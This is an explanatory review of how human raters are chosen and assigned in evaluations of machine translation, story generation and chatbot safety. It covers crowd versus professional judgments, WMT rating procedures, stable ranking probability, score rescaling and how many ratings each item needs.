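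The professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's, a significant gap. The researchers put it only 0.38 points ahead, which was not significant, although they made more judgments (2,088 against 1,785). The professionals also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13). But there were only five raters in total, and the groups differed in more than skill. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker, who may notice clumsy English more easily.

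Those figures cover only articles by Chinese writers. About half of the sentences in Microsoft's test were originally in English and had been translated into Chinese for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler, and on that half Microsoft's system came out slightly ahead of the human translation. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowd workers' original scores, they found that the workers had also rated the human translation significantly higher on text by Chinese writers. The crowd workers had noticed some of the difference, but including the translated text had helped to hide it.

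Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional translators and varied how much text they saw. The translators chose between the human and the Microsoft version of either a single sentence or a whole article. On single sentences, they thought the machine conveyed the meaning better 49.5 percent of the time and the human 41.4 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. On whole articles the figures were 37 and 52 percent, a statistically significant preference for the human. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car", and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency.

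| Raters | What they saw | Human translation against Microsoft's |
|---|---|---|
| 15 crowd workers per round (Hassan and colleagues) | Single sentences | No significant difference |
| Three researchers (Toral and colleagues) | Sentences with their neighbours | No significant difference |
| Two professionals (Toral and colleagues) | Sentences with their neighbours | Human better |
| Two professionals (Läubli and colleagues) | Single sentences | No significant difference in meaning |
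| Four professionals (Läubli and colleagues) | Whole articles | Human better |

Professional skill was not enough without context, and the little context the researchers had did not make up for their lack of professional skill. None of these studies gave whole articles to crowd workers, so we don't know how far context would have made up for their lack of skill. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, later combined the two studies and concluded that the parity result came from weaknesses in the evaluation. They also found significantly fewer errors in the human translation, which is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on raters' overall preferences.

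### Crowd and professional rankings of the same translations

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made the comparison on a much larger scale, using translations from the 2020 WMT contest. For each of two language pairs, they took ten sets of translations, two or three of them by people. Crowd workers and six professional translators scored them from 0 to 6, and six other professionals marked errors using MQM. WMT's own raters had already scored most of the translations during the contest. The table shows where each human translation ranked.

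| Human translation | WMT raters | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, A | Not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

Both panels of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, while WMT's raters ranked a human translation last in each language pair. But WMT also used a different method. For Chinese to English, its crowd workers compared each translation with a reference translation, without using the Chinese source. The two groups who scored from 0 to 6 make a fairer comparison because they used the same scale and both saw the surrounding document.

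For English to German, the systems' average scores ranged from 4.85 to 5.31 among 276 crowd workers and from 3.32 to 5.16 among six professionals, a range four times as wide. The two groups still ranked the systems in nearly the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.87). For Chinese to English, tau was only about 0.2, and the system that the 70 crowd workers rated highest came seventh in the professionals' ranking. Some of that disagreement may be due to chance, because the crowd gave one rating per translation and the professionals gave three.

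Professional translators might simply like the work of other translators. The two panels had no members in common, which rules out one person's taste as the explanation but not a taste shared across the profession.

### English teachers and crowd workers on stories

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reports a similar contrast for fiction. English teachers and workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated stories by people and by GPT-2, an early language model. The teachers could tell the two apart in quality, but the crowd workers could not, even after strict screening. The workers did better when they saw a human story next to a machine one, which gave them a reference point for their scores.

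In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), three English teachers rated a random mix of 200 GPT-2 stories and 200 human ones. They had a very clear preference for the human stories on every quality except grammar. Grammar is one of the easiest things to check in a story, so a rater who relies on it will see little difference between the human stories and GPT-2's.

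### What more crowd workers could and could not fix

In the English-to-German scores, the gap between the best and worst translations was a quarter as large for crowd workers as for professionals, the kind of shrinkage that the factor 2p − 1 describes. If individual ratings are equally noisy in both groups, crowd workers could detect the same difference with the same confidence, but they would need about 16 times as many ratings.

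Adding more crowd workers does not correct a bias they share. For the paraphrased German translation, linguists reworded existing translations as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. Professionals scored the result 0.37 points above the best machine translation, while crowd workers scored it 0.07 below. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easy to rate. If so, using 2,760 such workers instead of 276 would measure that preference more precisely but would not remove it.

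Unskilled raters don't necessarily favour machines, since they can be just as lenient towards a careless human. In the study by Toral and colleagues, the human translator of one text originally written in English left out words and made mistakes. Both professionals ranked that version below Microsoft's, while two of the three researchers ranked the two as equal.

### Newer systems and current contests

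These experiments are dated, since all the systems in them are from 2020 or earlier, and the contests have also changed. WMT now uses ESA, which covered 14 language pairs in the 2025 data that *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) analyses. WMT also runs a contest for automatic scoring methods. Professional translators who regularly mark MQM errors rated its 2023 news data, with eight for Chinese to English and ten for English to German, according to *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). It is harder to find out who rates the main contest. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* says that reports on major benchmarks often call raters "experts" but give little detail about their qualifications or training.

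The same work compares three groups of raters on eight Russian translations of each English text, one of which a person wrote. The first group is WMT's own raters from 2024. The second is a team of in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily any translation experience, who followed nearly the same ESA procedure as the WMT raters. The third is the 13 professional linguists who used the RATE process. All three groups ranked Llama3-70B last.

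| Raters | Median time per translation | Errors marked per translation | Score range, all eight translations | Score range without the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 13.8 | 9.6 |

The WMT raters recognised the weakest system about as clearly as the other raters did, but their scores for the remaining seven translations covered only half the linguists' range. The non-experts in the 2018 study showed the same pattern. The gap between Microsoft and Google was 69 percent as large in their scores as in the professionals', but the subtler gap between the human translator and Microsoft was only 37 percent as large. Rater skill seems to fall as the differences get subtler, which is a problem for anyone comparing the best current systems.

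Skill and effort both explain some of this. The in-house evaluators took more than four times as long as the WMT raters, and the linguists earned twice as much per hour as the in-house evaluators. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose system was in the comparison, although both the WMT raters and the linguists ranked it fifth.

The Yandex team also had in-house evaluators rate everything two more times to test the effect of extra raters. With three ratings per translation, the scores became more stable and the order moved slightly towards the linguists', but the evaluation could separate no more systems than before. The human translation stayed in third place. The linguists' overall scores put it narrowly first, probably because they scored fluency separately, while ESA raters are asked mainly about meaning. On accuracy alone, the linguists also placed the human translation third,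 behind two machine translations. This is some evidence that professionals don't automatically favour other translators.

*Beyond Prompts* extends the comparison to systems from the 2025 contest. For 300 pairs of translations, it counts how often a rater's error marks favour the same translation as a professional linguist's.

- Another professional linguist agreed on 75.3 percent of pairs.
- Native speakers without translation training agreed on 68.0 percent when they saw the two translations together, and on 65.0 percent when they saw them one at a time.
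- WMT's raters agreed on 42.7 percent.

WMT's raters probably left many pairs tied because they marked few errors, so the last figure doesn't necessarily mean they did worse than a coin toss. They missed far more errors than they invented. They found only 12 percent of the errors the linguists had marked, but 62 percent of their own marks matched a linguist's, compared with 44 percent of another linguist's marks. An automatic evaluator that merges the judgments of three AI models matched the linguists on 69.3 percent of pairs, slightly more than the untrained people did.

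### Selecting raters with a test

An evaluator who can't raise the average skill by adding raters can try to choose better ones. A good record on the platform is a weak guide to who they are. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. Of the 200 workers, 62 still failed an attention check, which was a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick particular answers.

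The workers also judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary came from the article. The researchers compared the workers' answers with their own, and 26 workers did well enough to continue. The next stage, about an hour of further rating, tested whether they could sustain the work, and 12 finished it. The whole procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 raters.

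Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534 among them, against 0.080 among 276 unscreened workers. Dropping unscreened workers afterwards for working too fast or doing very few tasks barely changed alpha, and taking the median of five workers at a time raised it only to 0.188. Using a statistical model that estimates each worker's competence raised alpha to 0.754 at the strictest setting, but that left 12 of the 30 tasks with no raters.

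The selected workers agreed closely with one another, but it is unclear whether their scores were accurate. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with expert scores (95 percent confidence interval −0.61 to 0.65). They also agreed with a separate group of workers from a commercial recruitment service, but a shared bias could also explain that agreement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that selected workers may need further training in correctness. Their test included questions with known answers, but it covered only three summaries, a small sample for judging a worker's skill.

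Achananuparp, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, where raters were mostly accurate but hardly agreed. To check occupation codes that software, including a language model, had assigned to job titles, they hired 27 workers who held Mechanical Turk's award for consistent quality and had scored at least 80 out of 100 on a test about occupations. Three workers rated each code from 1 (totally inaccurate) to 4 (totally accurate). The researchers checked up to 100 answers from each worker and found an average accuracy of 0.83, but agreement across the whole group, measured by alpha, was only 0.093.

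Among the high-accuracy workers, alpha rose to 0.21, which is still low. Most of the disagreement was between ratings of 2 and 3, where workers had to decide whether two related jobs were at the same level of seniority. Alpha reached 0.52 in cases with clear ratings of 1 or 4, although picking cases by their ratings partly guarantees a higher alpha. Using more skilled workers did not remove the difficulty of the middle categories, and clearer definitions might have helped more than further screening. The researchers kept everyone's ratings but gave accurate workers more weight in the average. This preserves three opinions per item but depends on the accuracy checks being right.

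### Experts who disagree

Experts can also disagree badly. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 21 AI-written analyses for a lung cancer study on a scale from 1 to 7. Twelve came from AI agents with access to a package of research methods and nine from AI models without it. The intraclass correlation between the experts' ratings of overall quality was −0.15. This measure compares the variation between outputs with the disagreement between raters, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. On average, the two experts' scores differed by 0.67 points, more than the 0.39-point advantage of the agents with the package.

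The experts were probably better than the negative number suggests. Two thirds of a point is a modest disagreement on a seven-point scale, but the analyses were so similar in quality that it obscured the differences between them. With only two raters and 21 outputs, the estimate is also very rough. This comparison, whose researchers work for the company behind the package, is weak evidence about medical experts in general.

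Non-experts agreed only a little better in the same study, with a correlation of 0.11 for quality. They also seem to have responded to different things than the experts did. For one model, Kimi K2.6, the package raised the non-experts' average by 1.68 points and left the experts' unchanged. Yao and colleagues suggest that it made the analyses more readable and better organised without fixing their methods, though the study included only three outputs from that model.

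Experts disagree just as clearly in larger samples. The six professionals who marked Chinese-to-English errors for Freitag and colleagues had similar workloads, but the harshest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per passage and the most lenient 3.50. In *Beyond Prompts*, one linguist found only 47 percent of the errors that another had marked in the same translations. Hiring professionals raises the average skill of the raters, but one professional's judgments are still a poor standard of correctness.

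## Translation systems rated by professionals: who should judge which output

Even experienced translators differ in how harshly they rate, so a ranking of translation systems can depend on who judges which output. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested several ways of assigning translations to raters. They collected three professional ratings of every translation, then used subsets of those ratings to simulate many smaller evaluations under different assignment rules.

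### The ratings

The translations came from the 2022 WMT contest. Fifteen systems translated 181 English documents into German, and 13 translated them into Chinese. Each count includes one human translator.

The raters saw the English text and one translation of it, and used MQM to mark errors in categories such as accuracy, fluency, style and terminology. A system's score is its average number of penalty points per segment, so lower is better.

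For German, the averages ran from 0.81 to 2.96, but three systems in the middle scored 1.16, 1.17 and 1.18. Over 1,315 segments, a difference of 0.01 in the average is about 13 points in total. If a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, a rater who grades three errors as major instead of minor raises the total by 12. Riley and colleagues suspect that this kind of harshness, rather than mistakes in doing the task, explains most of the differences between their raters.

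| | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 7 | 6 |
| Segment ratings | 59,175 | 79,443 |
| Batches of documents with the same three raters | 7 batches of 25 or 26 | 2 batches of 90 or 91 |
| Agreement between two raters' rankings from a single document (average tau) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Agreement between two raters' rankings from all the documents they shared (average tau) | 0.69 | 0.85 |

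The Chinese raters agreed less than the German raters about which systems did best on any one document, but more about which did best overall. This difference affects how to divide the work among raters.

### Stable ranking probability

Riley and colleagues measure how often repeating an evaluation would support its findings. They take two evaluations that follow the same rules and check whether every significant difference between systems in the first has the same direction in the second, even if it isn't significant there. The stable ranking probability is the share of ordered pairs of evaluations that pass this check.

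Suppose three evaluations of systems A, B and C give these results:

| Evaluation | Ranking, best first | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A above C, B above C |
| 2 | B, A, C | B above C |
| 3 | A, C, B | A above B |

Evaluation 2 supports evaluation 1 because it also ranks A and B above C. It reverses A and B, but evaluation 1 found no significant difference between those two. Evaluation 3 doesn't support evaluation 1 because it ranks C above B. Evaluation 1 does support evaluation 3, however, because both rank A above B. Three of the six ordered pairs pass (1 then 2, 2 then 1, and 3 then 1), so the stable ranking probability is 0.5.

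The measure is strict because fifteen systems make 105 pairs, and reversing a significant difference in just one pair counts as a failure. Riley and colleagues chose it because many of their systems were so far apart that almost any evaluation would separate them, and these easy pairs dominate an average such as Kendall's tau. They also tried about a dozen other measures, which all led to the same recommendations.

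An evaluation that finds no significant differences produces no findings that a repeat could contradict, so a method too imprecise to find any would score a perfect 1 on this measure. A high score counts in a method's favor only if the method also finds differences.

### How the simulations worked

Each simulated evaluation used real ratings and varied only in whose ratings counted.

1. Choose the rules to test and the number of documents.
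2. Draw that many documents at random, equally from each batch.
3. For each translation, pick one of its three raters according to the rules and take the rating that person actually gave.
4. Rescale the scores if the rules require it, rank the systems by average score, and test every pair of systems for a significant difference. The test shuffles the two systems' scores 500 times and keeps the segments of each document together.
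5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 fifty times with the same documents, then draw new documents.

In most of the tests, Riley and colleagues simulated 250 evaluations for each estimate and compared only those that used the same documents, which gives 12,250 ordered pairs. They kept the documents fixed because developers usually test new versions of a system on the same texts. The result therefore shows how much the ranking depends on which rater judged which translation.

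### One rater for all translations of a document

The choice of grouping had the clearest effect. Riley and colleagues compared three rules:

- One rater judges every system's translation of a document.
- Each rater judges equally many translations from each system, but they can be translations of different documents.
- Any rater can get any translation.

Giving all translations of a document to one rater made the rankings much more stable than having no rule for assigning them, however many documents the evaluation used. For German, it roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking. Balancing the systems across raters also helped a lot, but generally less.

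Giving each rater the same number of translations from each system keeps a lenient rater from pushing up one system's score. But a rater might be strict about style only in certain kinds of text, and might get one system's news articles and another system's social media posts. If the rater judges every system's translation of each text, that strictness affects all the systems alike.

This is a crossed design within each document, and it takes much less rating work than having every rater judge everything. The evaluator can still spread the documents over many raters. But the rater has to read the same text repeatedly, 15 times for the German systems.

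### Equal and unequal loads

On many rating platforms, including Mechanical Turk, raters can by default do as many items as they like, so fast raters end up with larger shares. A limit per person prevents this but slows the work down once the fast raters reach it. To see whether a limit is worth it, Riley and colleagues varied how evenly the raters shared the work, using normalized entropy:

evenness = −(sum over raters of p × log p) / log R

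Here p is a rater's share of the work and R is the number of raters. The result is 1 if everyone does the same amount and 0 if one person does everything. Only three people had rated each document, so the simulations couldn't reach 0. The lowest possible value for German is about 0.51, when three people cover all seven batches with shares of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. For Chinese it is 0.38, when two people do half each. The effective number of raters falls from 7 to 2.6 for German and from 6 to 2 for Chinese.

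For German, rankings were more stable when raters had equal workloads. This was expected, because equal workloads limit the influence of any one rater's preferences for particular systems. For Chinese, however, evaluations that relied on very few raters were more stable.

Riley and colleagues explain the conflict by the way the Chinese raters disagreed. An invented example with two systems, A and B, shows how this could work:

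| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | A better by 4 points | B better by 2 points |
| Document 2 | B better by 2 points | A better by 4 points |
| Both documents | A better by 2 points | A better by 2 points |

If either rater judges both documents, A wins by 2 points. If they take one document each, A wins by 8 points when Rater 1 takes document 1, but B wins by 4 when Rater 2 takes it. The raters disagree about each document but agree on the overall result, so the result is more stable when one rater judges both documents.

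This could well be what happened, but the example works only because the disagreements cancel exactly. If raters disagreed at random from one document to the next, one person's total would be as noisy as a total from several people, and concentrating the work would not help on average. The Chinese raters' disagreements must have cancelled better than that. With only six people, this may be peculiar to the group.

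The agreement figures behind the explanation aren't quite comparable either. Any two Chinese raters who worked on the same batch had 90 or 91 documents in common, while pairs of German raters with any overlap had 25 to 52. A ranking based on more documents is less noisy, so the larger overlap alone would raise agreement among the Chinese raters.

The small pool also limits what the simulation can show. There are nine ways to choose one of three raters for each of the two Chinese batches. If all nine are equally likely, about one in nine pairs of the most concentrated evaluations will use nearly the same ratings and almost certainly agree. Pairs of evaluations that divide the items evenly among raters also have about a third of their ratings in common, so it is unclear how much the overlap favours concentration.

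Riley and colleagues warn against attributing the conflict to the languages, because the systems, raters, batches and document lengths also differed. They still recommend equal loads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement on individual documents. They did not test whether training would reverse the Chinese result, and their raters were already experienced.

Giving each rater an equal share of the work is probably still safer. The Chinese evaluations concentrated on two raters were stable because almost any two of these raters would have produced a similar ranking, which an evaluator seldom knows in advance. If one of the two had strong personal preferences, half of the ratings would reflect those preferences.

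### Rescaling each rater's scores

An evaluator can also try to remove differences in harshness after the ratings are in. The usual method is to turn each score into a z-score:

z = (score − the rater's mean score) / the standard deviation of the rater's scores

When one rater judges all the translations of a document, the rater's severity already cancels out, so subtracting each rater's mean score doesn't change the ranking of the systems, but dividing by each rater's standard deviation can. Suppose a harsh rater gives system A 3 fewer penalty points than system B on half of the documents, and a lenient rater gives B 1 fewer than A on the other half. On average, A leads by 1 point. If the standard deviation is 6 for the harsh rater's scores and 1 for the lenient rater's, dividing by it shrinks A's lead to 0.5 and leaves B's at 1, so B ranks first overall.

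In the simulations, z-scores improved stability only modestly when the evaluation already followed the recommended assignment, but much more when the loads were very unequal or any rater could get any translation. For German, even with z-scores, evaluations with unequal loads weren't as stable as those with equal loads. For Chinese, rescaling could make up for the lack of grouping. Multiplying each rater's scores so that everyone had the same mean did nearly as well as z-scores in the ungrouped evaluations, but was less consistent elsewhere.

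Rescaling is riskier when raters see different material, because a rater's mean depends on the translations as well as on the rater. Knowles (2021) gives an example in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*. If someone scores four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0. The same 50 becomes 0.39 if the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. The rater may have been equally strict each time but judged worse or better translations.

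Knowles checked whether this affected WMT's official rankings from 2018 to 2020, which used z-scores. If rescaling removed only differences between raters, deleting one system from the data would leave the others in the same order. The table shows how many rankings changed order.

| System deleted | Rankings from single sentences (21) | Rankings from sentences in whole documents (25) |
|---|---|---|
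| Best | 0 | 17 |
| Worst | 4 | 18 |

When WMT used single sentences, nearly every task of 100 translations included all the systems. After it began to show raters whole documents, a task often had room for only some of them. A system could then benefit from appearing alongside weak systems, whose low scores pulled down the mean. Many of the changes in ranking were small swaps between systems of similar quality, but some affected the main findings. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English contest, the system VolcTrans was significantly better than every other. When Knowles lowered the scores of the human translations, VolcTrans no longer ranked alone at the top.

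These results are compatible with the gains Riley and colleagues found. Riley's raters judged a large mix of documents and systems, so most of the difference between two raters' average scores probably came from the raters. In much of the data Knowles studied, WMT had rescaled the scores task by task, because the records didn't show which tasks the same person had done. Knowles proposes giving each rater all the systems' translations of a document, or having every rater judge one common set of translations to estimate how strict each rater is.

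### One rating or two

Riley and colleagues also compared rating each translation once with rating half as many documents twice. They had only three ratings of each translation to draw on, so two double-rated evaluations of the same documents would share twice as many ratings as two single-rated ones and would agree more for that reason alone. To make the comparison fair, they changed the simulation to draw new documents for every evaluation.

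Rating twice as many documents once each consistently gave more stable system rankings than rating each document twice, because the systems' relative quality varied so much from document to document. This agrees with what Dorner and Hardt proved for a simpler model, but here the raters were trained professionals marking errors in translations. The evidence on chatbot safety in the next section supports collecting many ratings per item instead.

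### From the same rater to the same screen

A rater who judges all the translations of a document one at a time may still treat them inconsistently. In their comparison of rating formats, Song and colleagues had the same three professionals judge every translation of a document. They looked at errors that raters had marked in wording shared by two translations. When raters saw one translation at a time, they marked 27 percent of these errors in both translations for Chinese to English and 45 percent for English to German. When they saw the two side by side, the figures rose to 68 and 79 percent.

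Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the raters did the single translations in 2023 and the pairs in 2024. Consistency also rose, but by less, between translations that had not appeared together. Even so, experienced raters missed or ignored many errors that they had marked elsewhere. Crossing removes a rater's severity from the comparison only if the rater is equally severe each time.

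Zouhar and colleagues propose contrastive ESA, a version of ESA that shows several translations on one screen. In their English-to-Japanese test with ten systems, each rater saw all the translations of a document, spread over several screens. Showing three translations at a time instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7 and the average gap between two raters' scores from 20 points to 17. Ranking stability hardly changed, with tau rising from 0.80 to 0.81.

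Showing translations together has a small drawback, because a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen. The top two systems were only 0.6 points apart when raters saw three translations at a time, so the effect could matter when systems score close together. Zouhar and colleagues chose the translations for each screen at random, which spreads the disadvantage across systems.

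### Assignment at WMT in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 WMT contest, each rating task took about an hour, went to one rater and included translations from several systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). This is looser than giving one rater every translation of a document. Each segment normally got two ratings, but the two language pairs scored with MQM had only one per segment. For the languages that used ESA, every rater also did the same control task, which makes it possible to estimate how strict and reliable each rater is. Knowles had proposed something similar four years earlier.

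The number of raters varied enormously between languages. The table shows five examples, with the correlation between raters' scores on the control task.

| Language pair | Raters | Correlation between raters | Range of the systems' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8 to 89.2 |
| English to Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5 to 88.4 |
| English to Serbian | 4 | 0.57 | 41.8 to 94.2 |
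| English to Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 79.8 to 90.3 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9 to 78.5 |

Raters agreed most on Egyptian Arabic, but several systems scored below 5 out of 100, often because they wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Failures like that are easy to agree on. The Japanese raters agreed much less, but each supplied only 2.5 percent of the ratings on average, while the Ukrainian ranking depended entirely on two people. Kocmi and colleagues list a single rater for Czech to German and English to Czech.

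For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, using a contrastive method and "dynamic sampling". The call for the accompanying automatic scoring contest (WMT, 2026) lists contrastive ESA as the method for collecting human ratings. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists the organisers' paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

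Dynamic sampling usually means using the ratings so far to choose what to rate next, for instance by collecting fewer ratings of clearly weak systems. This saves money, but it can interfere with the safeguards above. If strong systems appear mostly beside other strong systems, their neighbours are no longer random, so the half-point disadvantage doesn't average out.

### Stable but wrong

All of these tests measure whether repeating an evaluation gives the same ranking, not whether that ranking is right. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that makes rankings less variable could also move them away from the true order.

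Rescaling can bring the two goals into conflict because it reduces the influence of raters who mark many errors, even if they are observant and not harsh. Riley and colleagues also tried a version that gives more weight to raters who mark more errors, on the theory that experts seldom mark false errors but often miss real ones. This version did little to improve stability in the ungrouped evaluations. We can't tell from this result whether the theory is correct, because a measure of stability can't show which ranking is more accurate.

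*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* compares in-house evaluators with WMT's raters and concludes that the choice of raters may matter even more than the rating method. *MQM Re-Annotation* tests a second review, in which an expert goes through a finished set of error marks and deletes, changes or adds to them. The first set can come from the same expert, a colleague or an automatic system.

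A translation researcher re-examined the Serbian results from the 2025 WMT contest. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and the contest asked for Cyrillic. Some raters had marked every word of a Latin-script translation as an error without looking for other mistakes, and their scores for such translations ranged from 10 to 90. Elsewhere, they had failed to mark words that don't exist in Serbian. The researcher re-rated nine of the translation sources on 40 documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did best, but Claude 4 and ONLINE-B fell to about the level of UvA-MT, which had trailed them by around 14 points in the official ranking. This was one person's judgment of a small sample, but even full agreement among the original four raters would not have revealed the problem.

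## Chatbot safety rated by 123 people: how many raters each item needs

Riley and colleagues concluded that professional translators should rate each translation once, so that the budget covers as many documents as possible. Using data on chatbot safety and offensive comments, researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have since argued that an evaluation often needs more than ten ratings per item. The recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

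### 350 conversations and 123 raters

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across three age groups and four ethnic groups. Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation, for a total of 43,050 ratings. Most such datasets have only three to five raters per conversation.

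For each reply, the rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. A rating with no "yes" but at least one "unsure" counted as unsure, and one with only "no" answers counted as safe. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work. The ratings from the other 104 were just over 60 percent safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

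The dataset also records who gave each rating, which few public datasets do. Suppose 30 percent of raters call one reply unsafe and 30 percent call another unsafe. These could be the same people, who object to most things, or two groups with different concerns. An evaluator can't tell which from anonymous ratings. If they are the same people, the result depends on how many strict raters the evaluator happened to recruit.

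Five raters give only a rough idea of how opinion divides on a single reply. If 30 percent of people would call it unsafe, there is a 17 percent chance that none of five randomly chosen raters will, and a 16 percent chance that at least three will. The standard error of the estimated share who would call it unsafe is 20 percentage points with five raters, 14 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

Five is nevertheless a common choice. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people rate 107,620 social media comments in sets of 20, with five ratings per comment. Raters disagreed in some way about 85 percent of the comments. The researchers chose five after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. For 78 percent of those comments, the share of raters who found the comment toxic was within 10 percent of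 its final value after five ratings. This test makes five ratings look better than they are, because they are half of the ten that set the final value. By the tenth rating, every comment would have passed, however much people disagreed.

### A simulation with one model made worse

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied how many ratings it takes to tell which of two models predicts human ratings more closely. A program that screens chatbot replies for safety is one such model.

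No dataset had enough ratings to show directly how many raters each item needs, so the researchers simulated cases with a known answer. For each item, the simulator draws an average and a spread similar to those in a real dataset, then generates K human ratings from that distribution. Model A's K responses come from the same distribution, so A matches human opinion as well as a second group of people would. Model B's average is off by a random amount on each item. Any evaluation with enough data should show that A is better.

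On simulated toxicity ratings, the smallest budget that achieved this was 2,000 ratings, 100 on each of 20 comments. Halving B's largest possible error raised the smallest budget to 10,000 ratings. Both figures are for mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's mean rating of an item and the human mean. Homan and colleagues conclude that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures.

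Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, adapted the simulator to ratings that fall into categories, such as safe, unsure and unsafe. For a single reply, it works like this:

1. Draw the probability of each answer, say 60 percent safe, 10 percent unsure and 30 percent unsafe.
2. Use these probabilities to generate K human ratings and K responses from model A.
3. Draw another set of probabilities at random, say 10, 10 and 80 percent, to serve as noise.
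4. Mix the two sets, with 30 percent weight on the noise. Model B's probabilities become 45, 10 and 45 percent.
5. Generate K responses from model B.

Once they had N items, the researchers scored both models against the human ratings. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the results with simulations in which the two models were equally good. They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item.

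The best split depended heavily on the measure. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and people's shares of each answer. For example, if the model's shares are 45, 10 and 45 percent and people's are 60, 10 and 30 percent, the total variation is 0.30. The table shows the smallest budgets that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. D3code is a set of 4,554 texts that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

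| Simulated data | Budget for accuracy | Ratings per item | Budget for total variation | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) use these results to recommend adding items if an evaluator only wants to know whether a model matches the majority, and adding raters, often to more than ten per item, if the range of opinion matters. They estimate that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the balance between items and raters suits the measure.

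### Why the measure changes the answer

Total variation and mean absolute error both measure a distance on each item, then average across items. Distances can't be negative, so random errors on different items don't cancel. Even a perfect model gets an error above zero if its few responses happen to differ from the few human ratings.

In this invented example, ratings have a standard deviation of one point. Model A's true average equals the human average, and model B's is 0.3 points off on every item.

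| Ratings per item | A's average distance from people | B's average distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

With one rating per item, chance differences hide nearly all of B's error. If the total number of ratings stays fixed, going from 1 to 100 ratings per item makes the gap about seven times as large but raises its standard error by only about half.

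Accuracy, by contrast, becomes worse at showing that model B is the weaker one as the number of responses per item grows. In the example of the 60, 10 and 30 percent reply, a mildly worsened model would still answer "safe" more often than anything else. With more of its responses, "safe" is more reliably the most common answer, so the score no longer reflects B's errors. Pandita and colleagues show this with 2,500 simulated toxicity ratings and a milder worsening of B. Model A had the higher accuracy in 86 percent of runs with one rating per comment, but in only 41 percent with 100.

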